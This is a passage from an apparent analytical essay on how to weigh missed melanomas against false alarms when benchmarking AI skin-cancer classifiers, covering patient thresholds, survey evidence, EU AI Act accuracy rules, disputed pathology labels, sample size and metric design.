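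So even a probability contains some judgement about harm, but reporting it leaves most of the decision open, while reporting only "refer" or "discharge" leaves none of it open. DermaSensor falls in between because it scores the lesions it flags from 1 to 10 but gives no score for those it labels "Monitor". A doctor who is less cautious than the manufacturer can use the scores to decide which flagged lesions to refer, but a more cautious doctor has no scores for choosing among the "Monitor" lesions.

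When DERM discharges a patient without a doctor's involvement, it applies a rule that someone set in advance. Jeffrey's division of labour could still work if the developer supplied calibrated probabilities and the health service chose the threshold. But the finished system would still contain a judgement about harm, whoever chose the threshold.

### Each patient's threshold or a common one?

Some philosophers and doctors think it is wrong to fix one threshold for every patient, because patients fear different outcomes. They would rather show the probability to a doctor, who can choose the threshold with the patient. Alternatively, the patient could fill in a questionnaire about attitudes to risk, like the ones financial advisers use, and the software could adjust its recommendation to the answers.

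Suppose one woman would accept 100 needless biopsies to avoid one missed melanoma, and another would accept only 10. The first should then have a biopsy if her lesion's chance of being melanoma is above about 1%, and the second if it is above 9.1%. With a common threshold of 3.2%, both would have a biopsy at a 4% chance, which is wrong for the second woman, and neither would at a 2% chance, which is wrong for the first. Their own thresholds lead to different decisions only when the chance is between 1% and 9.1%, so personal thresholds matter little if the classifier puts few lesions in that range.

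A patient's threshold is hard to measure. People may answer differently when they hear "a 97% chance that it's harmless" than when they hear "a 3% chance of cancer". Many have never heard of overdiagnosis, so they can't weigh it against a miss, and some have no settled view. Someone would have to choose a default for the software to use with these patients.

Age raises a different problem because it changes the harm of a missed melanoma. If an 85-year-old who dies of melanoma loses 5 years of life instead of the average 20.4, m falls from 30 to about 7 and the threshold rises to 12%. A service that used this threshold for old people would knowingly miss more of their melanomas. People would disagree about whether this is a sensible use of biopsies or discrimination, and better data would not settle the disagreement.

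The best argument for a common threshold is that patients don't bear all the costs of their own false alarms. On the earlier estimates, a false alarm that ends with a clinic visit costs about 0.01 QALYs, of which about 0.008 is the price of the appointment. In the NHS, taxpayers and other patients bear that part. About half of the harm from a biopsied false alarm falls on them too. If one false alarm in five leads to a biopsy, someone who counted only their own harm would put m at a little over 100, when the figure for everyone together is about 38. (The service also pays to treat melanomas that it finds late, so 38 is somewhat too low.)

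When a doctor and patient are discussing a biopsy, the patient's attitude to risk should carry a lot of weight. But when software discharges people automatically, no patient is consulted, and the threshold affects everyone in the queue. A public body that answers for both the missed cancers and the waiting list is better placed to choose the threshold than a company whose sales depend on freeing appointments. Patients who disagree can still ask to see a clinician.

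Benchmark organisers have no patients to consult, so they can only publish a ratio, or a range of ratios, and say where it came from.

### Experts, biopsies and QALYs

Asking experts is the quickest way to get a ratio, and they can judge rare errors that no one has studied. But experts disagree. In the monitoring experiment by Barata and colleagues, the same classifier removed 14 of 55 melanomas with the experts' median thresholds and 27 with their lowest thresholds.

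The same expert may also give different ratios depending on how the question is asked. A dermatologist might say they would remove 100 harmless moles to avoid missing one melanoma, but also say that a biopsy is justified once the chance of melanoma reaches 5%, which implies a ratio of 19. Asking the question both ways takes little time and shows how firm the figure is.

Another approach is to work out the ratio from what doctors do. The ratio depends on the most doubtful lesions that a doctor still chooses to biopsy. The number of harmless lesions removed per melanoma is a poor substitute because it averages over obvious melanomas and doubtful spots. In PROVE-AI, the New York study, dermatologists biopsied about 5 other lesions for every melanoma. Among the 175 lesions they would have left alone after seeing the algorithm's scores, there were 43 others for every melanoma.

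Those 175 lesions also show why doctors' biopsy decisions are a poor guide to their values. Wanting to biopsy them all fits an m above 43, and wanting to leave them fits a lower one. The dermatologists switched from one choice to the other after they saw the scores. Their views about the harm of melanoma can hardly have changed in between, so the scores must have changed how likely they thought melanoma was. To infer a ratio from a doctor's biopsies, we would have to know how likely the doctor thought melanoma was in each lesion. Fear of a lawsuit or a fee for each procedure could also affect the number of biopsies.

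QALYs make the steps of the judgement visible, so critics can dispute one input at a time. The values for health states often come from asking people how many years of life they would give up to avoid a condition. This method works reasonably well for serious, lasting illness but badly for six weeks of worry about a mole, because many people would not give up any life to avoid that.

The QALY estimates of m ran from 5 to 700, mostly because nobody knows how fast a missed melanoma advances or how soon someone finds it. Better data on what happens to missed melanomas could reduce that uncertainty, but a survey of people's preferences can't.

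Economists also ask what people would pay. The European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input* describes a Dutch survey about skin-cancer apps. The survey's researchers cautioned that willingness to pay did not necessarily show how important people considered a service. People could offer similar sums for quite different reasons. A rich person can also offer more than a poor person who is equally afraid of melanoma.

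### What 2,300 people in the UK preferred

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature mattered. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes one on AI that helps detect skin cancer in primary care. GP and researcher Owain Jones and colleagues recruited more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs across the UK. Participants chose between AI technologies that differed in accuracy, cost, place of use, backing from clinical guidelines and the range of skin tones in the data behind them.

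All of these features affected people's choices, but avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and more to GPs than to patients or the public. Participants also preferred a tool that a professional uses in a GP surgery to one that patients use alone at home.

A Cambridge doctoral thesis from January 2025, *The application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to the triage of suspicious skin*, reports much the same ranking. A low false-negative rate came first, but a low false-positive rate and testing on all skin tones also mattered. In separate interviews, people worried most about missed cancers but also feared that too many false alarms would burden already stretched services. The features and participant groups in the two experiments are so similar that they may be the same experiment, so the thesis should not count as independent confirmation.

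Neither account gives the numbers that would turn these preferences into a cost ratio. Researchers usually give each option a total value V, by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. They then find the weights, or coefficients, that best fit

chance of choosing option 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(V₂ − V₁))

Dividing the coefficient for misses by the coefficient for false alarms gives the rate at which people trade one for the other. A finding that something "mattered most" is much less informative, because it can depend on the range of options the researchers offered. A miss rate that varies from 1% to 30% will look more important than one that varies from 1% to 3%.

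Even with the coefficients, there would be another step. Suppose, as an invented example, that people would accept a rise of 10 percentage points in the false-positive rate to cut the false-negative rate by one point. What this implies for the ratio depends on how common cancer is:

cost ratio = 10 × share of lesions without cancer ÷ share with cancer

| Share of lesions that are cancers | False alarms accepted per missed cancer |
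|---|---|
| 16% | 53 |
| 6% | 157 |
| 1% | 990 |

Unless participants know how common cancer is, we can't tell which of these they have in mind. Asking about numbers of people would be better. For example, participants could compare a tool that misses 5 cancers and raises 2,000 false alarms among 10,000 patients with one that misses 10 and raises 1,000.

The ratio people give may also depend on which cancer they imagine. The University of Bristol and the thesis both describe preferences about missing "skin cancer", with no separate result for melanoma and BCC. Suppose people say that a missed skin cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms. If they are thinking of melanoma, m is 20. If they are thinking of a typical mix, in which a fifth of the cancers are melanomas and each melanoma counts as much as ten other cancers, m is about 71. The public may well think of melanoma when they hear "skin cancer",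 while GPs see far more BCCs.

The University of Bristol concludes that developers should prioritise reducing missed skin cancers without adding to health services' workload. Taken literally, the first part favours classifier A from the invented example, which misses 10 cancers while B misses 18. But A misses three times as many melanomas as B, and most participants seem unlikely to want that. Researchers could find out with an experiment that lists missed melanomas and missed BCCs separately and explains what usually happens to each group of patients. The coefficients would then give both m and b.

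Who should set the ratio depends partly on why GPs and the public differ. GPs may care more about misses because they have seen patients die of melanoma, which is a reason to listen to them. They may instead fear being blamed for a missed cancer more than for a wasted appointment, which is a much weaker reason.

### "Appropriate" accuracy in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" here means how well a system does its intended job, not the share of correct outputs. The Act sets no minimum score, but developers must list the metrics they used, justify them, and report accuracy for relevant groups of people.

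Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use melanoma detection to argue that developers can't meet this duty without making value judgements. Developers have to choose metrics and test data, and decide how to balance the metrics and what result is good enough. Even the obvious standard, "as good as a human", doesn't specify whether the human is an average doctor or the best one. The required performance may also depend on the device's role. A system that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologists, while one that only supports a family doctor might be acceptable with a lower score.

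Official technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect them to cover mainly procedure. European standards bodies usually avoid hard moral questions, and there is no scientific agreement on acceptable error rates. The paper's example includes only melanomas and harmless moles. If BCC were included, a developer could report one sensitivity for all cancers, and it is unclear whether the Act would require a separate figure for melanoma. Its rule about groups covers groups of people, such as those with dark skin, not types of disease.

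The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the law firm Taylor Wessing gives the new starting date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists missing standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The accuracy standard was still in development.

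Medical devices could still be exempted from most of the Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission proposed this in December 2025. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* reports that the Council and Parliament did not adopt the exemption in their May 2026 agreement, but that the Commission is to gain the power to limit the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. The German testing association TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that the exemption could return through a separate reform of medical-device law.

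### Can anyone decline to choose?

A developer could make the value judgement explicit by multiplying the penalty for one kind of error by a fixed factor, as m does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this is controversial because it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. Some philosophers think such things have no common measure.

"Efficiency" understates the harm of false alarms, since an appointment spent on a harmless mole may be one that another patient with melanoma needed. But even without that word, someone could object that no number of wasted mornings adds up to a death, or that there is no fact about whether the right ratio is 30 or 300.

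The usual alternative is to report sensitivity and specificity separately and set a minimum for each. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that setting these minimums still means weighing missed cancers against false alarms. Suppose a regulator requires 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and three devices each sort 10,000 lesions, of which 600 are cancers.

| Device | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cancers | False alarms | Result |
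|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 95% | 70% | 30 | 2,820 | passes |
| D | 94% | 90% | 36 | 940 | fails |
| E | 100% | 69% | 0 | 2,914 | fails |

Preferring C to D means accepting 1,880 more false alarms to find six more cancers, which makes sense only if a missed cancer is at least 313 times as bad as a false alarm. Preferring C to E means missing 30 more cancers to avoid 94 false alarms, which makes sense only if a missed cancer is at most about 3 times as bad. The regulator never chose a ratio, but the rule implies these two, which contradict each other. The rule also treats a missed melanoma and a missed basal-cell carcinoma as equally bad.

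A defender of separate minimums could answer that the regulator wasn't trying to minimise harm. Perhaps it wanted a rule that hospitals could understand and companies would find hard to game. Those are good reasons for a simple rule, but the patients whose cancers device E would have found are still harmed. An implied ratio shows how the rule weighs death against inconvenience, but it doesn't prove that the two share a true scale.

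Companies and regulators may also avoid stating the ratio because a document that equates one missed melanoma with 30 needless visits would look bad in court, even if a device designed around that ratio saved lives. But if nobody states the ratio, patients and doctors can't object to it.

Someone who doubts that there is a single correct ratio can still rule out the extremes and compare the options over the remaining range. If b is 3, anyone who sets m between 10 and 100 should prefer classifier B to classifier A, and either classifier to flagging every lesion or flagging none.

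## How much of the asymmetry can one weighted score carry?

Classifier B beats classifier A over a wide range of m, but its lead comes from only four melanomas. When we compare the classifiers by their totals, we assume that those four are equally dangerous, that their labels are right, and that another clinic would see the same mix of lesions. Each of these assumptions can fail, but most of the failures have at least a partial remedy.

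### Melanomas of unequal danger

The middle estimate of m averages two very different numbers. Missing a stage I melanoma adds about 9 percentage points to the risk of death, but missing a melanoma in situ adds about 0.9. If 60% of early melanomas are in situ and the average harm is 30, a missed in situ melanoma counts for about 6.5 and a missed stage I melanoma for about 65.

This can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose A's six missed melanomas are all in situ and B's two are both stage I. With b = 3, A's total falls from 372 to 231 and B's rises from 288 to 358.

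The remedy is to give each lesion its own weight. Lombardo and colleagues write the total loss as the number of misses times the average loss per miss, plus a correction for each missed case that differs from the average. The corrections roughly cancel out if the misses are a typical sample. In a simulation with customer data, a score based on averages ranked results well unless about 2% of the customers or fewer brought in more than about 60% of the revenue. The invented clinic would fall outside that range, since its eight stage I melanomas would be 8% of the cancers and account for 62% of the harm that misses could do. However, the simulation assigned its predictions at random, whereas a real classifier may repeatedly miss the same kind of tumour, such as the pale, lumpy melanomas that grow fast, so that the corrections don't cancel out.

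Weighting each error according to the lesion requires data that many image collections lack, especially tumour thickness, body site and age. A collection from eight German university hospitals records all three, and researchers can apply to use it. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) describes its 792 suspicious lesions. Of the 199 invasive melanomas, 103 were at most 1 millimetre thick and 37 were more than 4 millimetres.

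Thickness can improve the score, but it helps the classifier less because it is hard to judge from a picture and nobody measures it until after the biopsy. In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven observers classified 184 melanomas as in situ or invasive and were right 67% to 76% of the time. Answering "invasive" for every melanoma would have been right for 60% of them.

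Clinicians know the body site from the start, so the classifier's threshold can vary with it. Suppose a false alarm has a weight of 1, and a missed BCC has a weight of 1 on the back and 6 beside the eye (invented figures). The classifier should then flag a possible BCC when its probability is above 50% on the back and above 14% beside the eye.

### Labels that pathologists dispute

Giving each lesion its own weight makes the score depend even more on the pathologist's diagnosis, because the weight rises tenfold at the border between in situ and invasive melanoma. Haggenmüller and colleagues had eight experienced pathologists classify all 792 lesions as invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ, mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Fewer than five agreed on 33% of invasive melanomas up to 1 millimetre thick, compared with less than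 4% of thicker ones.

The panel also changed 14.9% of the diagnoses that the hospitals' own pathologists had made. It reclassified 41 melanomas as moles or other conditions, and 15 moles as melanomas. A benchmark that used the hospitals' labels would have penalised a classifier for not calling those 41 lesions melanoma.

The experts had only one standard stain per lesion. They might have agreed more often in practice, where extra stains or skin photographs can settle a difficult case. The panel disagreed with only 5.7% of the labels from a hospital that requires two pathologists for every melanoma diagnosis and routinely uses extra stains.

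*Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* reports a similar problem among 121 pigment-cell tumours that specialists reviewed at a melanoma centre. The diagnosis changed radically in a quarter of cases, and five supposed moles turned out to be melanomas. These tumours were probably harder to diagnose than average.

*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports that, of 254 images in the widely used public collection HAM10000 that were difficult for classifiers, 245 had a diagnosis confirmed under the microscope, so the researchers doubt that wrong labels explain the errors. This is stronger evidence against careless labelling than against disagreement between pathologists, who also work from the microscope.

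A few disputed labels can decide a weighted comparison. When B flags a lesion labelled melanoma and A does not, A's penalty total rises by 30 and B's stays the same. If the lesion is really a mole, A should get no penalty and B should get 1, which shifts the comparison by 31 in A's favour. B leads by 84, so A would move ahead if three of the four extra melanomas that B found were really moles.

Testers can compute the total with and without the disputed lesions and check whether the ranking changes. They can also split the label in proportion to the pathologists' votes. If five of eight pathologists call a lesion melanoma, the penalty could be 5/8 of 30, or about 19, for not flagging it and 3/8 of 1 for flagging it. This treats the vote as a probability, which is only an approximation because all eight could be wrong in the same way.

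### Chance, multiplied by m

Even with perfect labels, a test set contains only a sample of the melanomas that a classifier will meet. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% would miss about 10 of the 99 melanomas in the ISIC 2024 test set. The standard deviation is

√(99 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 3

At m = 50, three melanomas more or less move the total by 150, although the classifier itself is no better or worse.

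| Melanomas found | Measured sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 89 of 99 | 90% | 82% to 94% |
| 18 of 20 (classifier B) | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 14 of 20 (classifier A) | 70% | 48% to 85% |

At m = 30, B's missed melanomas add 60 to its total, but given the interval, that contribution could be anywhere from about 17 to 180. Melanomas make up only 2% of the lesions in that test but produce about 86% of the chance variation in B's total.

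A and B sort the same lesions, so only the melanomas on which they disagree can show which is better at finding melanoma. Suppose B finds every melanoma A finds and four more. If the two were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same classifier one time in eight, so this result is weak evidence that B is better.

A tester would need 4,100 to 7,300 lesions from this clinic, including roughly 80 to 150 melanomas, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between totals of 372 and 288 at the usual 5% significance level. The lower figure applies if the classifiers' mistakes overlap as much as possible, and the higher one if their mistakes are unrelated. Smaller differences take more lesions to detect. Telling a melanoma sensitivity of 95% from one of 90% takes about 150 to 440 melanomas.

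Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. Among the classification papers that used a separate test set, the median size was 500 images. The typical lead over the next-best method was one percentage point of accuracy, and confirming a lead that small would take at least eight times as many images. In 86% of the classification papers, there was more than a 5% chance that the method claimed to be best was not really better. These figures are for accuracy, which counts every image equally, and a score that depends mainly on a few melanomas is noisier.

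The ISIC 2024 contest could not reliably separate its best entries, even with hundreds of thousands of images. Kurtansky and colleagues report that the top five scores differed by less than 0.001. Three of the five prize winners had climbed more than 700 places from the provisional ranking, which used different patients.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain the score is, but only more melanomas can reduce that uncertainty. The easiest way to get them is to oversample melanomas deliberately. With 200 melanomas instead of 20, and the results scaled back to the clinic's numbers, the standard deviation of B's melanoma penalty falls from 40 to about 13.

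### Matching the clinic's case mix

A test set with extra melanomas no longer resembles a clinic, and a weighted total depends on how common each condition is. To correct for this, testers can multiply the cost of each lesion by

share of that condition in the clinic ÷ its share in the benchmark

Lombardo and colleagues and Flores and colleagues both derive versions of this rule that combine the shares with the costs of errors.

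Suppose a benchmark has 200 melanomas, 300 BCCs and 500 benign lesions, and the clinic has 20, 80 and 900 per 1,000. Each melanoma in the benchmark then counts for 0.1 of a lesion, each BCC for 0.27 and each benign lesion for 1.8. If A and B keep the same sensitivities and specificity, their totals at m = 30 and b = 3 are

| | A | B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark as collected | 1,945 | 880 | 500 |
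| Reweighted to the clinic | 372 | 288 | 900 |

Only the corrected totals describe the clinic. Without the correction, flagging everything looks best and B seems more than twice as good as A.

Reweighting can also change which classifier ranks first. In a clinic with only 5 melanomas per 1,000 lesions but still 80 BCCs, the totals are 240 for A and 246 for B. A general ranking of classifiers may therefore be wrong for a particular hospital.

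Common scores without explicit error weights can have this problem too. One is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well a test's outputs agree with the true conditions and equals 1 when they match perfectly. In an example from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), the coefficient for a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity drops from 0.70 to 0.56 when the share of cancers drops from a half to a tenth, even though the test is unchanged.

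Like Elkan's correction for probabilities, this one assumes that each condition looks the same in both places, which only local testing can check.

### When flagging everything wins

As m rises, flagging every lesion eventually does better than A or B. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider a model clinically useful at a given weighting of misses against false alarms only if it does better than both flagging everyone and flagging no one.

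Flagging everyone looks good partly because the total counts the 900th false alarm the same as the first, but a real clinic has limited appointments. Suppose it can see only 200 of the 1,000 patients and picks at random among those flagged. It finds about 4 of the 20 melanomas if everyone is flagged, about 10 with A's flags, and about 14 with B's. Flagging everyone is a poor policy in this clinic, however large m is.

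*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* distinguishes decisions a clinic can make one at a time from decisions that share a fixed quota. With a quota, the clinic should fill its places in order of expected harm. At m = 30 and b = 3, a lesion with a 6% chance of melanoma should go ahead of one with a 40% chance of BCC. The ratio of m to b still matters a great deal, but m itself matters much less because the number of flags is fixed.

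Kurtansky and colleagues tested a limit of this kind, in which a dermatologist would look at only the 15 highest-scoring lesions on each patient. The winning entry caught cancer in 73% of the patients who had it, and the best submission on this measure caught it in 79%. Because the number of lesions is capped, a program can't improve its result by flagging more of them.

### Five ways to report A and B

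Benchmark organisers could report the results of A and B in several ways.

| Design | Result for A and B | What a reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| One cost matrix, m = 30 and b = 3 | 372 against 288, so B wins | Which cancers each one misses |
| Cost curve over m, with b = 3 | A wins below m = 9, B above it | What happens at other values of b |
| Crossover ratio | B wins if m is more than 3b | How much better the winner is |
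| At least 85% of melanomas and 75% of BCCs, then highest specificity | A fails, B passes | The cost ratio behind the minimums |
| Separate rates for melanoma, BCC and benign | 70%, 95% and 80% against 90%, 80% and 80% | Which one does less harm |

Technical guidance strongly supports using a single cost matrix. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against macro F1, which treats one decision about a lesion as several separate detection problems. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that speech researchers have long used expected cost to test systems that recognise a speaker or a language.

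*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) also recommends expected cost when some confusions are worse than others. Its guidance came from 73 experts through repeated rounds of surveys and voting. But it warns that one score for several classes can hide poor results on one of them. For example, a classifier that found all 20 melanomas, missed 36 of the 80 BCCs and raised 180 false alarms would have a total of 288, the same as B, but few dermatologists would regard the two as interchangeable. The paper therefore recommends reporting results for each class alongside the total, or on their own if nobody can estimate the costs.

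Van Calster and colleagues raise a different objection, that expected cost hides poor calibration when the tester picks the cut-off with the lowest cost on the test data. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a cost ratio of nine, the cut-off should be 10%, but on data from 894 women the lowest expected cost came at 6% because ADNEX underestimated the risk. Net benefit applies the 10% cut-off and so includes the harm from that error. Expected cost does the same if the tester sets the cut-off from the cost ratio beforehand.

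Doctors also disagree about the ratio. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%, which correspond to ratios from 19 to 1.5. A cost curve allows for this disagreement by showing the total at every plausible ratio.

| m, with b = 3 | A | B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 222 | 238 | 900 |
| 9 | 246 | 246 | 900 |
| 30 | 372 | 288 | 900 |
| 100 | 792 | 428 | 900 |

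These totals use fixed outputs. For a classifier that gives probabilities, the cut-off would fall as m rises, so the curve would be flatter. Flores and colleagues trace such graphs to work on the economic value of weather forecasts. Machine learning researchers later reinvented them.

A contest needs a single score, which can be obtained by averaging the curve. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It amounts to averaging the loss evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1, which gives far too much weight to implausible ratios, as does the weighting suggested for the H-measure. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* proposes restricting the average to a plausible range, such as 1% to 9%, or roughly m = 100 to m = 10.

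This still leaves a choice about how to average. Spreading the weight evenly over thresholds in that range puts half of it on values of m below about 19. The paper's alternative, a restricted form of log loss, spreads the weight evenly over the logarithm of m, which puts half of it on values below about 32. Both scores are designed for one disease, so including b would require extending them.

The crossover ratio avoids averaging. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, ties between classifiers appear as straight lines on a plot of sensitivity against false-alarm rate. The slope depends on the cost ratio and on how common the disease is. A and B have the same false-alarm rate, so they tie when B's gain on melanoma equals its loss on BCC:

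m × melanomas × 20% = b × BCCs × 15%

The crossover is m = 3b with four BCCs per melanoma and m = 12b with 16 per melanoma, as in the clinic where melanomas are rare. A wins in that clinic at m = 30 and b = 3 because m is then only 10b. Readers can compare the crossover with their own view of the two diseases without accepting anyone else's m.

The crossover is imprecise because the test included only 20 melanomas. Its results are compatible with a true lead for B of one melanoma instead of four, which would make the ratio 12, or of seven, which would make it about 1.7.

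Minimum sensitivities would have rejected the classifier that missed 36 BCCs, and doctors understand them easily. Maier-Hein and colleagues accept specificity at a target sensitivity as one option for tests with a yes-or-no result, provided that testers set the cut-off on separate data. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for such minimums in decision theory, because reaching 90% sensitivity may require very different probability thresholds in different populations. They reject partial AUC, the ISIC 2024 metric, for the same reason. (The two groups overlap, and Van Calster belongs to both.)

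Checking that a classifier meets a minimum sensitivity also requires enough melanoma cases. B found 90% of the melanomas, but 20 cases are too few to be confident that its true sensitivity reaches the required 85%. Even a classifier that found every melanoma would have to be tested on 29 melanomas to show, with 95% confidence, that its sensitivity is above 90%.

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical benefit such as a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease. They also object to treating a class as important because it is rare. But their review covers only yes-or-no outcomes, so it is not enough to decide how to weigh melanoma against basal-cell carcinoma.

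Reporting separate rates is the most open design but the least useful for choosing a winner. Readers who want a winner will probably combine the rates themselves, and if they simply average the three, they get balanced accuracy with its accidental weights. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend publishing the full confusion matrix, which lets anyone calculate a total with their own m, b and case mix.
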